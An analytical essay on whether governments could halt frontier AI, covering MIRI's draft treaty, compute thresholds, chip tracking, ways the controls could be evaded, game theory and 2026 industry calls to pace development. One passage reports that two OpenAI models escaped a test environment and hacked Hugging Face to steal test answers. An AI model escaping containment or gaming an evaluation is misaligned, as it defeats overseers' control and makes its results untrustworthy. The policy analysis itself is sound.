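Published models are partly outside both governments' reach, because nobody can recall the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the chain. But the law firm Paul, Weiss cautions that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. If Fable had been open-weight, Anthropic could still have obeyed Lutnick's letter, but people who had downloaded the model in its first three days would have kept their copies.

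The American government might even struggle to stop the publication of the next open-weight model. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it only a narrow path to regulating such models. Most of the strongest ones are also Chinese, so their makers need not obey American law.

Open-weight models still need hardware, which gives the authorities some control over their use. Many people use them through cloud companies, which could refuse to run them, but smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

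### Who would have to agree?

A few people could stop the strongest models for a short time. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could agree to switch off the best models now in use, and the United States government could probably achieve the same by sending each company a letter. Neither group would need anyone else's help. But open-weight models are so close behind that other developers would probably match the withdrawn models within months.

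The smallest coalition that could plausibly stop frontier AI development for longer is the governments of the United States and China. If the United States acted without China and persuaded the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cut off China's supply of chips and equipment more completely, Chinese laboratories would slow down, perhaps a great deal. But they would probably continue, because they built their present models under American restrictions and would keep the chips they have.

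Even the two governments together would eventually need other countries' help. By the rough shares in the 2025 survey, about 10% of AI computing power is in other countries. If the world has ten million AI chips, which is probably an underestimate, that is a million chips, enough for at least ten of the largest training runs Barnett describes. Those chips have many owners, including American companies that Washington could give orders to. Few of the other owners would at first have the skilled staff to build a leading model, but a rich country that had not joined the halt could probably hire such staff over several years.

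Stopping people from using AI would take a much larger coalition. The same million chips could fill 125,000 eight-chip machines, each able to run a frontier-sized model, so every country with a substantial data centre would have to take part. The armed forces would have to take part too, and Barnett warns that governments may be unwilling to let outsiders track the chips in secret military sites. For a full halt, universities, small firms and private owners would also have to cooperate, because they could run published models without permission.

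## What would a lasting halt have to control, and how fast would that control weaken?

If the United States, China and every other country with large data centres agreed to a halt, they would need rules that inspectors could check and that would keep working as chips spread and training methods improved. The most detailed draft of such rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a halt because it expects that AI much smarter than people would, by default, lead to human extinction.

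### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The treaty mainly limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model and how many chips anyone may keep in one place without registering them. It counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100.

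| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | over 10²⁴ operations | banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training a new model | under 10²² operations | free |
| Training an existing model further | over 10²³ operations | banned |
| Keeping AI chips together or linked | over 16 H100s' worth | owners register them within 120 days and accept monitoring |
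| Moving AI chips | any | 14 days' notice and approval |

Scher and colleagues chose the training limits and the chip limit to fit together. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone cheating with an unregistered set would need two years to reach the upper training limit. A lower chip limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, which is well above their own limit of 16.

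Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site, which is feasible while so few factories make them. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At registered sites, they would check what the chips were doing, for instance by measuring power use or by rerunning a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. If they could not be confident what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off. Each country would also have to accept up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year, slightly more than the 18 a year that New START allowed.

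The research rules are the most intrusive part of the treaty. They would ban work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. They would also forbid publishing, funding or teaching the banned research. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but think the treaty would fail without them.

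The paper describes its numbers as best guesses. The training limit is slightly below what near-frontier models needed as of August 2025. For example, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

### What it would take to stop people using AI

The treaty would halt the building of new models but let people keep using existing ones, including the versions of ChatGPT available when it took effect. MIRI has also defined a halt more broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described it as a worldwide moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier AI, which might have to last for decades.

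To stop use as well, inspectors would have to find machines that the treaty exempts. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of the largest freely available models take up about 1,000. Anyone with half a million dollars could therefore own an unregistered machine that runs one of these models. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit could be lowered to eight chips, but many smaller models would still fit on eight.

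The treaty allows existing models to be used, which looks riskier now than it did in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that those models did not seem good enough at AI research for their use to matter much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at the relevant skills, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

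Barnett classes a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful one. Governments would then need to control the use of such a model even if it harmed no one itself. If a model already in circulation meets this definition, halting the building of new models would no longer be enough.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks what could stop governments from imposing a halt if they later wanted one. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

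| Group | Development | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing chips become too scattered to track | difficult |
| | New chips become impossible to track | difficult |
| | Owners defeat the monitoring | possible |
| Training limits | Developers can train across many small sites | difficult |
| | Training methods keep improving | almost impossible |
| | New kinds of AI need far less training, or models gain ability by running for longer | almost impossible |
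| | Research bans fail | difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one | almost impossible |
| | Its weights get out | almost impossible |
| | Someone releases a model that can spread and run without human help | almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI | difficult |
| | AI companies gain political influence | possible |
| | States refuse inspections | possible |
| | Nobody is willing to punish violations | possible |
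| | AI development spreads to more countries, or the great powers fall out | difficult |

All five developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse involve ideas or files, which people can copy at almost no cost. Governments could in principle buy back chips or repair a diplomatic quarrel, but they cannot erase knowledge of a training method once it has spread.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, not a calculation. MIRI wants governments to act soon, which gives it a reason to describe the deadline as close. But Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, or how many untracked chips would be too many.

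### Chips outside the register

A lasting halt would have to limit the number of unregistered chips, which can be large even when they are a small share of the total. If the world had ten million AI chips and inspectors registered 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for the largest training run that Barnett describes.

The stock is also growing fast. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady rate of 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the computing power of all AI chips ever sold would come from the past twelve months' sales, and a halt ordered a year from now would have to cover about 2.5 times as much computing power as one ordered today.

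Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 18% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up outside the United States and China. Even if this share stays the same, the number of chips outside the two countries will grow with the world total.

Barnett adds that governments might undermine the register themselves. A state that expected a halt could stockpile chips beforehand to keep some AI of its own after the rules took effect. Smuggling would add to the untracked stock by an unknown amount.

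### Training on scattered chips

The chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. If each group of chips could work alone for longer before sharing its results, a developer could use many small sites connected by the internet. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on how to do this.

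By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year. Two hundred such sets at separate sites could perform 10²⁶ a year if splitting the work didn't slow it down. The 3,200 chips would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and large companies could afford. The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so linking the sets this way would be illegal. But each site would look permissible on its own, so inspectors would have to notice that the sites were connected.

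Barnett suggests that internet providers could watch for suspicious data transfers, or that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored machines. Governments could also lower the number of chips people may keep unregistered, which would bring more universities and small firms under inspection.

### Better methods and a fixed limit

A limit on operations restricts the computing used to train a model, which limits its capability only indirectly. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a model that once required a training run above the limit can eventually be made with one below it.

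Suppose a capability now takes C operations, the legal limit is T, and better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years the capability takes C/gᵗ operations. The limit fails when this falls to T, which happens after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years.

The highest estimate of C for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. But Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶. Another user replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the company's strongest models could be exceptions. With the treaty's limit of 10²⁴, C/T is therefore at most about 940 and may be 100 or less.

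| Yearly improvement (g) | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ (C/T = 100) | From 9.4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ (C/T = 940) | From 10²⁶ to 10²² (C/T = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 years | 38 years | 51 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 6.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

The last column shows when developers could reach the capability without needing anyone's permission. Until then, inspectors would at least see the training runs of everyone who obeyed the rules.

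If C/T is 100, a 25-year halt requires g to stay at or below about 1.2. Researchers could make no more progress in those 25 years than they make in about four years at g = 3. Research would have to slow to about a sixth of its pace at g = 3, or a tenth of its pace at g = 6.

Governments could lower T as methods improved, and the treaty lets the technical body do so at short notice. But a limit is useful only while people cannot easily exceed it with unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the permitted number of chips would have to shrink at the same rate as the training requirement. At g = 3, a limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after a year and one after two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to start inspecting ordinary computers. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous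 model.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten a 25-year halt to about 14 years, even if g otherwise stayed at 1.2.

### How fast are methods improving?

Barnett estimates that past progress was between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use 3, and Ho and colleagues estimate about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The range is wide partly because capability has no agreed unit, and researchers can compare different models on different tests. But even the lowest figure is far above 1.2, so the disagreement is about whether a fixed limit would last one year or six.

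The newest evidence gives no single value for g, but it suggests that progress remains fast. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports an estimate that text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times as fast in 2026 as in 2022–2025. Improvement on other measures of their ability did not speed up as much, and researchers have not agreed on why.

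Some gains don't require a better base model. Radar Digital describes three successive Claude Sonnet models that predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan uses them to show how much reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, can add. The treaty needs its separate limit on further training because developers could otherwise stop building new models and still make the old ones considerably better.

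The training-compute threshold in California's SB 53, an AI safety law, already looks too high. Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation when it supported the law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ because the higher figure could miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Legislators can lower the threshold in a reporting rule every year or two, but if a treaty banned training, the United States and China would both have to agree to each change.

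### If the large experiments stopped

All these estimates of g come from an industry that spends enormous sums on experiments, and a halt would end the largest experiments. McCandlish still considers computing power important to AI research. We can therefore reasonably expect g to fall under a halt, but we don't know how far.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to training methods work only at large scale. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a new design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers limited to the small run might never notice that the design was useful, and even if they did, they could not get its full benefit under the treaty.

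Davidson thinks the effect is probably small in the case he studies, where AI might rapidly speed up its own development. It should matter more during a halt, because nobody could legally work at the scale where these methods become useful.

If ending large experiments halved the pace of research progress, the limit would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2 at g = 3. For it to last 25 years, progress would have to slow by about five-sixths.

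Stopping big experiments alone seems unlikely to achieve that. Someone with sixteen H100s could still do about fifty runs a year, each of 10²² operations, without exceeding the free limit. They could test many ideas that way, even if some of the best would look unpromising. Success would therefore also depend on the ban on research.

### How many researchers would governments have to watch?

Barnett sees an advantage in how few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate from the credits on published models that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They add that a much smaller group, probably hundreds, is commonly thought to be critical. David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget.

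Governments could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people and pay them to do something else. In 1994 several countries set up a centre that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Larger groups would be much harder to manage. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

A long halt might also reduce the number of experts. Many of today's researchers would move to other work or retire within 25 years, and universities could not legally train replacements in the banned fields. American nuclear engineering lost suppliers and experienced staff this way during its long pause. However, papers and programs would survive, so a new group could relearn much of what the old one knew.

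The more serious objection is that AI may take over the researchers' work, which Barnett says would make restrictions on people far less effective. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, and the company now publishes a measure of how much of that work they do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much frontier research still depends on a few thousand people.

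If a model can do the work of a good researcher, inspectors would have to watch the chips that run it as well as human researchers. The treaty permits existing models to run, so a government would have to monitor what users ask those models to do, or withdraw that permission.

### Chips wear out, but copies do not

A halt might also become easier to maintain over time, because hardware does not last. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically have a life of only a few years, but that is probably how long they stay worth using while better ones keep arriving. If factories stopped making AI chips, owners would look after the old ones and use them for longer.

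Nobody seems to have good data on how long that could go on. At the invented rate used earlier, a loss of a sixth of the remaining chips each year, about 16% would still work after ten years and 1% after 25. After 25 years, about 100,000 of ten million chips would be left, enough for 12,500 eight-chip machines. This assumes that nobody makes replacements, but the treaty allows them so that existing AI services can keep running.

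Better methods would also offset the wear. If a sixth of a hidden stock of chips fails each year and methods improve 1.2-fold, the stock stays equally useful for training (5/6 × 1.2 = 1). At g = 3, it becomes 2.5 times as useful each year, even with fewer working chips. Wear therefore helps a halt on building only if research has almost stopped.

Model weights last as long as someone keeps copying them. An ordinary training run places copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett says that proving a developer has deleted them all is an unsolved problem. A company could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to convince a rival government that it had.

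A halt could not control models that have already been published, because strangers hold the copies. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using these models, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Published models can already be dangerous if misused. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

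Published models threaten a halt on building less than better methods do, because a stored copy does not become more capable. They are the main difficulty for a halt on use, and running them keeps getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, secret AI use that cost $100,000 in one year would cost about $7,700 the next year and $600 the year after that. The price would probably fall more slowly under a halt, because part of the fall comes from better chips and newer models, which a halt would stop.

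Existing chips can also do more than their raw speed suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A hidden stock of chips might therefore serve more people than inspectors would guess from its size.

A government determined to end all use of AI would have its best chance if it immediately stopped the production of AI chips and waited for the old ones to fail. That would take a decade or more, and smaller models would still run on ordinary laptops. To remove those, the government would also have to stop the production of laptops or control what people run on them.

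## Would the people in control keep the halt in place?

The stock of AI chips would shrink only if governments kept the factories closed, and a limit on training would keep working only if they kept lowering it. The people in control would have to keep choosing the halt for 25 years, and they could end it whenever they changed their minds.

### What they would give up

Roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in "those same equities", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That third probably covers all shares, in which case AI-linked shares make up about 13% of American wealth. A government that permanently ended AI use would wipe out much of the value of those AI-linked shares, including savings held by its own voters and officials. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*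 (2026) that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since sold them, so it would now have to justify a permanent shutdown to its shareholders.

The laboratories also depend on their own product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. One employee had not written any code for about five months. The code that AI has already written adds to this dependence. Programmers recorded about a billion changes on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week. If AI disappeared, people would have to maintain that code by hand, including some that nobody may have read closely.

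Governments have reasons to keep AI. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an earlier Mythos model found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important computer systems. A state that switched off such models would be easier to attack for anyone who had kept one. Iran's rulers exempted people they needed from their internet blackout, but a full halt has no exemptions, so ministers and generals would lose access too.

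### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

These losses are harder for a country to accept if a competitor might keep AI after it gives AI up. Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to halt AI or continue. The numbers are invented ratings of how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

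| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A gets 5 by continuing and only 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. A therefore continues in either case, and so does B, so they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got if both had halted.

Signing a treaty does not change these numbers, since each state would still gain by breaking it in secret. Verification changes what a cheat can expect. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and the other state then starts again at once, the cheat gets 1 instead of 5. Cheating is worth

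p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p,

which is less than the 3 from an honest halt if p is more than one half. Fairly weak inspections could therefore be enough. But the standard rises with the prize. If having AI alone is worth 50, inspectors need to catch about 96% of cheats, and more than that if a cheat can keep some of the head start after being caught.

Anthropic thinks AI is harder to inspect than most weapons because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are far easier to hide than missile silos. The parties would also have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Anthropic considers none of this impossible in principle, but points out that governments took decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier arms treaties.

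The dilemma also depends on both states wanting to win the race. Suppose they believe the winner would probably lose control of its AI, so that continuing alone is worth only 2. Each would then halt if it were sure the other would, and otherwise continue. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Inspectors here mainly have to reassure honest states, which is easier than deterring dishonest ones.

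Some people in the AI labs seem to see it this way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sees it simply as a race. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, adding that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

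Fear of losing control applies mainly to future models. Few people expect existing models to escape and destroy their owners, but these models still give an army or a company a real advantage. A halt on using today's AI is therefore closer to the original dilemma than a halt on building much more powerful AI, and governments would need stronger inspections to sustain a halt on use.

### Leaders who inherit the halt

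The United States would hold at least six presidential elections during a 25-year halt. If the halt depends on both the American and Chinese governments, and each independently has a 98% chance of keeping to it in any given year, it has a 36% chance of lasting 25 years. If it depends on five such governments, the chance falls to 8%. For two governments to have a 50% chance of sustaining the halt, each would have to be about 98.6% reliable every year. In practice the chances are not independent, because if one government left, the others would probably follow. A habit of compliance might also make later years safer than early ones.

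*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar commitment problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States would be promising to limit its use of AI, not to give it up, but two of the difficulties the paper describes also apply to a halt.

The type shift problem is that other countries judge a promise by the character of the government that makes it, but leaders are replaced and their aims change. A rival that trusts the present American leaders may reasonably doubt the next ones. The power shift problem is that a penalty which looks severe today may look trivial to a government that expects AI to make it far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could also behave well for years and break its word once it had the advantage.

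A government can commit itself to a promise by making it publicly, so that breaking it would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough when there is a great deal to gain by breaking the promise, and they note that American voters might not punish a leader for cheating a foreign adversary. They have more hope for "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make it difficult or impossible to break the promise later. For a halt, this would mean dismantling chip factories, so that a successor who wanted AI back would need years to rebuild them. However, the leaders who dismantled the factories would have to go without them too, and a country that did it alone would be vulnerable to its rivals.

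Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions than about the worst case. Rivals do not know whether AI can give one country decisive power, or whether the United States will gain it first, so a modest increase in trust might keep them from doing anything drastic. They may also need reassurance only until they catch up. That helps with a crisis lasting a few years, but much less with a halt that has to last a generation.

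### Are the gains too large to refuse?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that past bans are a poor guide because few technologies, if any, could have raised output tenfold. They give roughly even odds that by 2100 AI will bring about explosive growth, which they define as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. An economy growing at 30% would be about three times as large after five years as one that started out equal and grew at 3%, and about 340 times as large after 25. A country that halted AI could therefore give up far more than France did when it banned printed cotton.

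The closest precedents they found are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export certain machines. People smuggled out the machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans as futile. This is good evidence that foreigners will go to great lengths to get a technology that makes them rich. But English factories used the machines throughout, so England's failure to reserve them for itself is little evidence about whether rivals could agree to stop together.

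Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI could bring overwhelming military advantage as well as wealth. They expect governments to coordinate to some extent, but not well enough to prevent AI from spreading. They conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, though they do not rule it out.

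One weakness of this argument is that a ruler does not receive the whole gain, and may receive none of it if he loses power because of the technology. The gains are also only forecast, while leaders can already see a threat to their position. If AI is as powerful as Erdil and Besiroglu think, it is also more frightening in a rival's hands. Larger gains increase the temptation to cheat, but they also give a state that expects to lose the race a stronger reason to propose a joint halt.

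Erdil and Besiroglu later founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*). The company aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further than the earlier paper, arguing that AI that fully replaces workers is inevitable because it will be far more useful than tools that only assist them. They say people can choose only between speeding it up and waiting for others to build it.

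In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this as total technological determinism and argues that people can still steer which technologies come first. Karpf also thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. The founders of an automation company have an obvious interest in the opposite conclusion, but they could still be right.

The larger problem is that the argument is about whether full automation will come, not when. Something inevitable can still happen 25 years late, and a delay that long is enough for a durable halt. American reactor approvals, for instance, resumed after 34 years. But Drago and Karpf do not claim that anyone could keep all AI out of use for so long. They defend steering the technology, which is much easier.

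### What powerful people asked for in 2026

In its June report, Anthropic said it expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios describes Anthropic as the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause. Anthropic saw little point in pausing alone, because that would mainly change who was ahead. Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the proposal as workable only if both the United States and China took part.

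Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in 2023 that regulation would become more plausible if AI systems failed visibly enough to scare people. Such a failure came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI paused some of its training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic later did the same.

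A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

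*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on September 12. Anthropic's chief executive set out the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to reach terms with China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

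Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe how Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty.

1. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. The next would require states to test models for such dangers before release.
3. A harder one would set a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself.
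4. The hardest would slow all AI development substantially, or pause it.

Even the strictest of these would leave existing models running. Altman likewise said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Sandra Wachter, who studies regulation at Oxford, thought even a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" because so many companies and governments would have to cooperate.

The subject reached the United Nations later in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and that the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and none of the larger proposals could work without the United States. But the White House has since agreed with China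 on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Others wanted to go further. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) until 2040 through a verified slowdown. According to Axios' *First look*, the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban it permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

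### Slowing development and stopping use

Almost all of these proposals are about models that nobody has built yet.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | frontier development, if rivals also stop | stay |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | nothing yet; it seeks tools for a later slowdown | stay |
| AI Futures Project | the approach to superintelligence, until 2040 | stay |
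| Amodei, September | the pace of frontier development | stay |
| Sanders bill, September | superintelligence, permanently | apparently stay |
| Aguirre, September | the most dangerous capabilities, especially self-improvement | stay if their makers meet safety rules |

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. His proposal comes closest to a halt on deployment, since he wants countries to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets. But he also wants companies to build controllable AI tools for science and medicine. Of the groups discussed so far, only MIRI has defined a halt to include deployment.

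The public campaign has the same focus. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories were self-selected, so the number measures organised concern, not general opinion. The prohibition also would not take away any tool they already used.

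That difference would matter a great deal to an elected government. A voter can fear superintelligence and still use a chatbot every day. Banning superintelligence would take nothing away from that voter for now, while banning chatbots would immediately affect more than a billion users. A serious AI accident could make a chatbot ban more popular, especially if an ordinary public model caused it.

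Anthropic's actions have been more modest than the statements. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he still wanted it to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic chose on its own to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

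The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On his optimistic assumption that dangerous AI is six more generations of Claude away, the waits would add 12 weeks in all. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors do not seem to have minded the waits.

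A company that moves first gives up more than one that waits for a common rule, so 14 days is not a fair measure of what Anthropic would accept if everyone stopped. But the delay came after a summer in which AI systems had escaped and hacked other companies, and after the heads of the leading laboratories had publicly said they were worried. If that much alarm produced delays of only weeks, it is hard to imagine the same people switching off their products for decades without a much greater shock.

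### Do these calls serve the leading companies?

Critics suspect the leading companies of asking for rules that would protect their lead. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, made a similar objection. Under Amodei's plan, a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on how fast the technology may advance. They would also need a waiver from competition law, which normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

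Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, some of his colleagues urged the AI laboratories to show that they are serious by immediately agreeing on a common pace that third parties could verify.

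The leading companies can benefit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed, but their interest helps predict which restrictions would last. A leading company has good reason to defend a rule that keeps newcomers behind it, but not a halt that closes its own service. Self-interest could therefore make a slowdown last longer than a full halt, while also moving the slowdown towards reserved use.

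### Keeping AI for themselves

A leader who fears AI in other hands has little reason to give up his own. In the table of payoffs, having AI alone is worth 5 and a joint halt only 3. He can probably get the 5 if the only others who might have AI are his own citizens, because they cannot respond by building a frontier model. He cannot get it against a rival state, because the rival will continue too and both will get 1.

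States that want to keep AI for themselves therefore need to form a group like the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would be the United States and China.

Such an arrangement would be easier to sustain than a full halt in several ways. The armed forces would keep their models, and a new president would inherit an advantage instead of a sacrifice. Inspectors would not have to prove that neither government had a secret model, because both could have one openly. But the arrangement would not end the race between the two governments.

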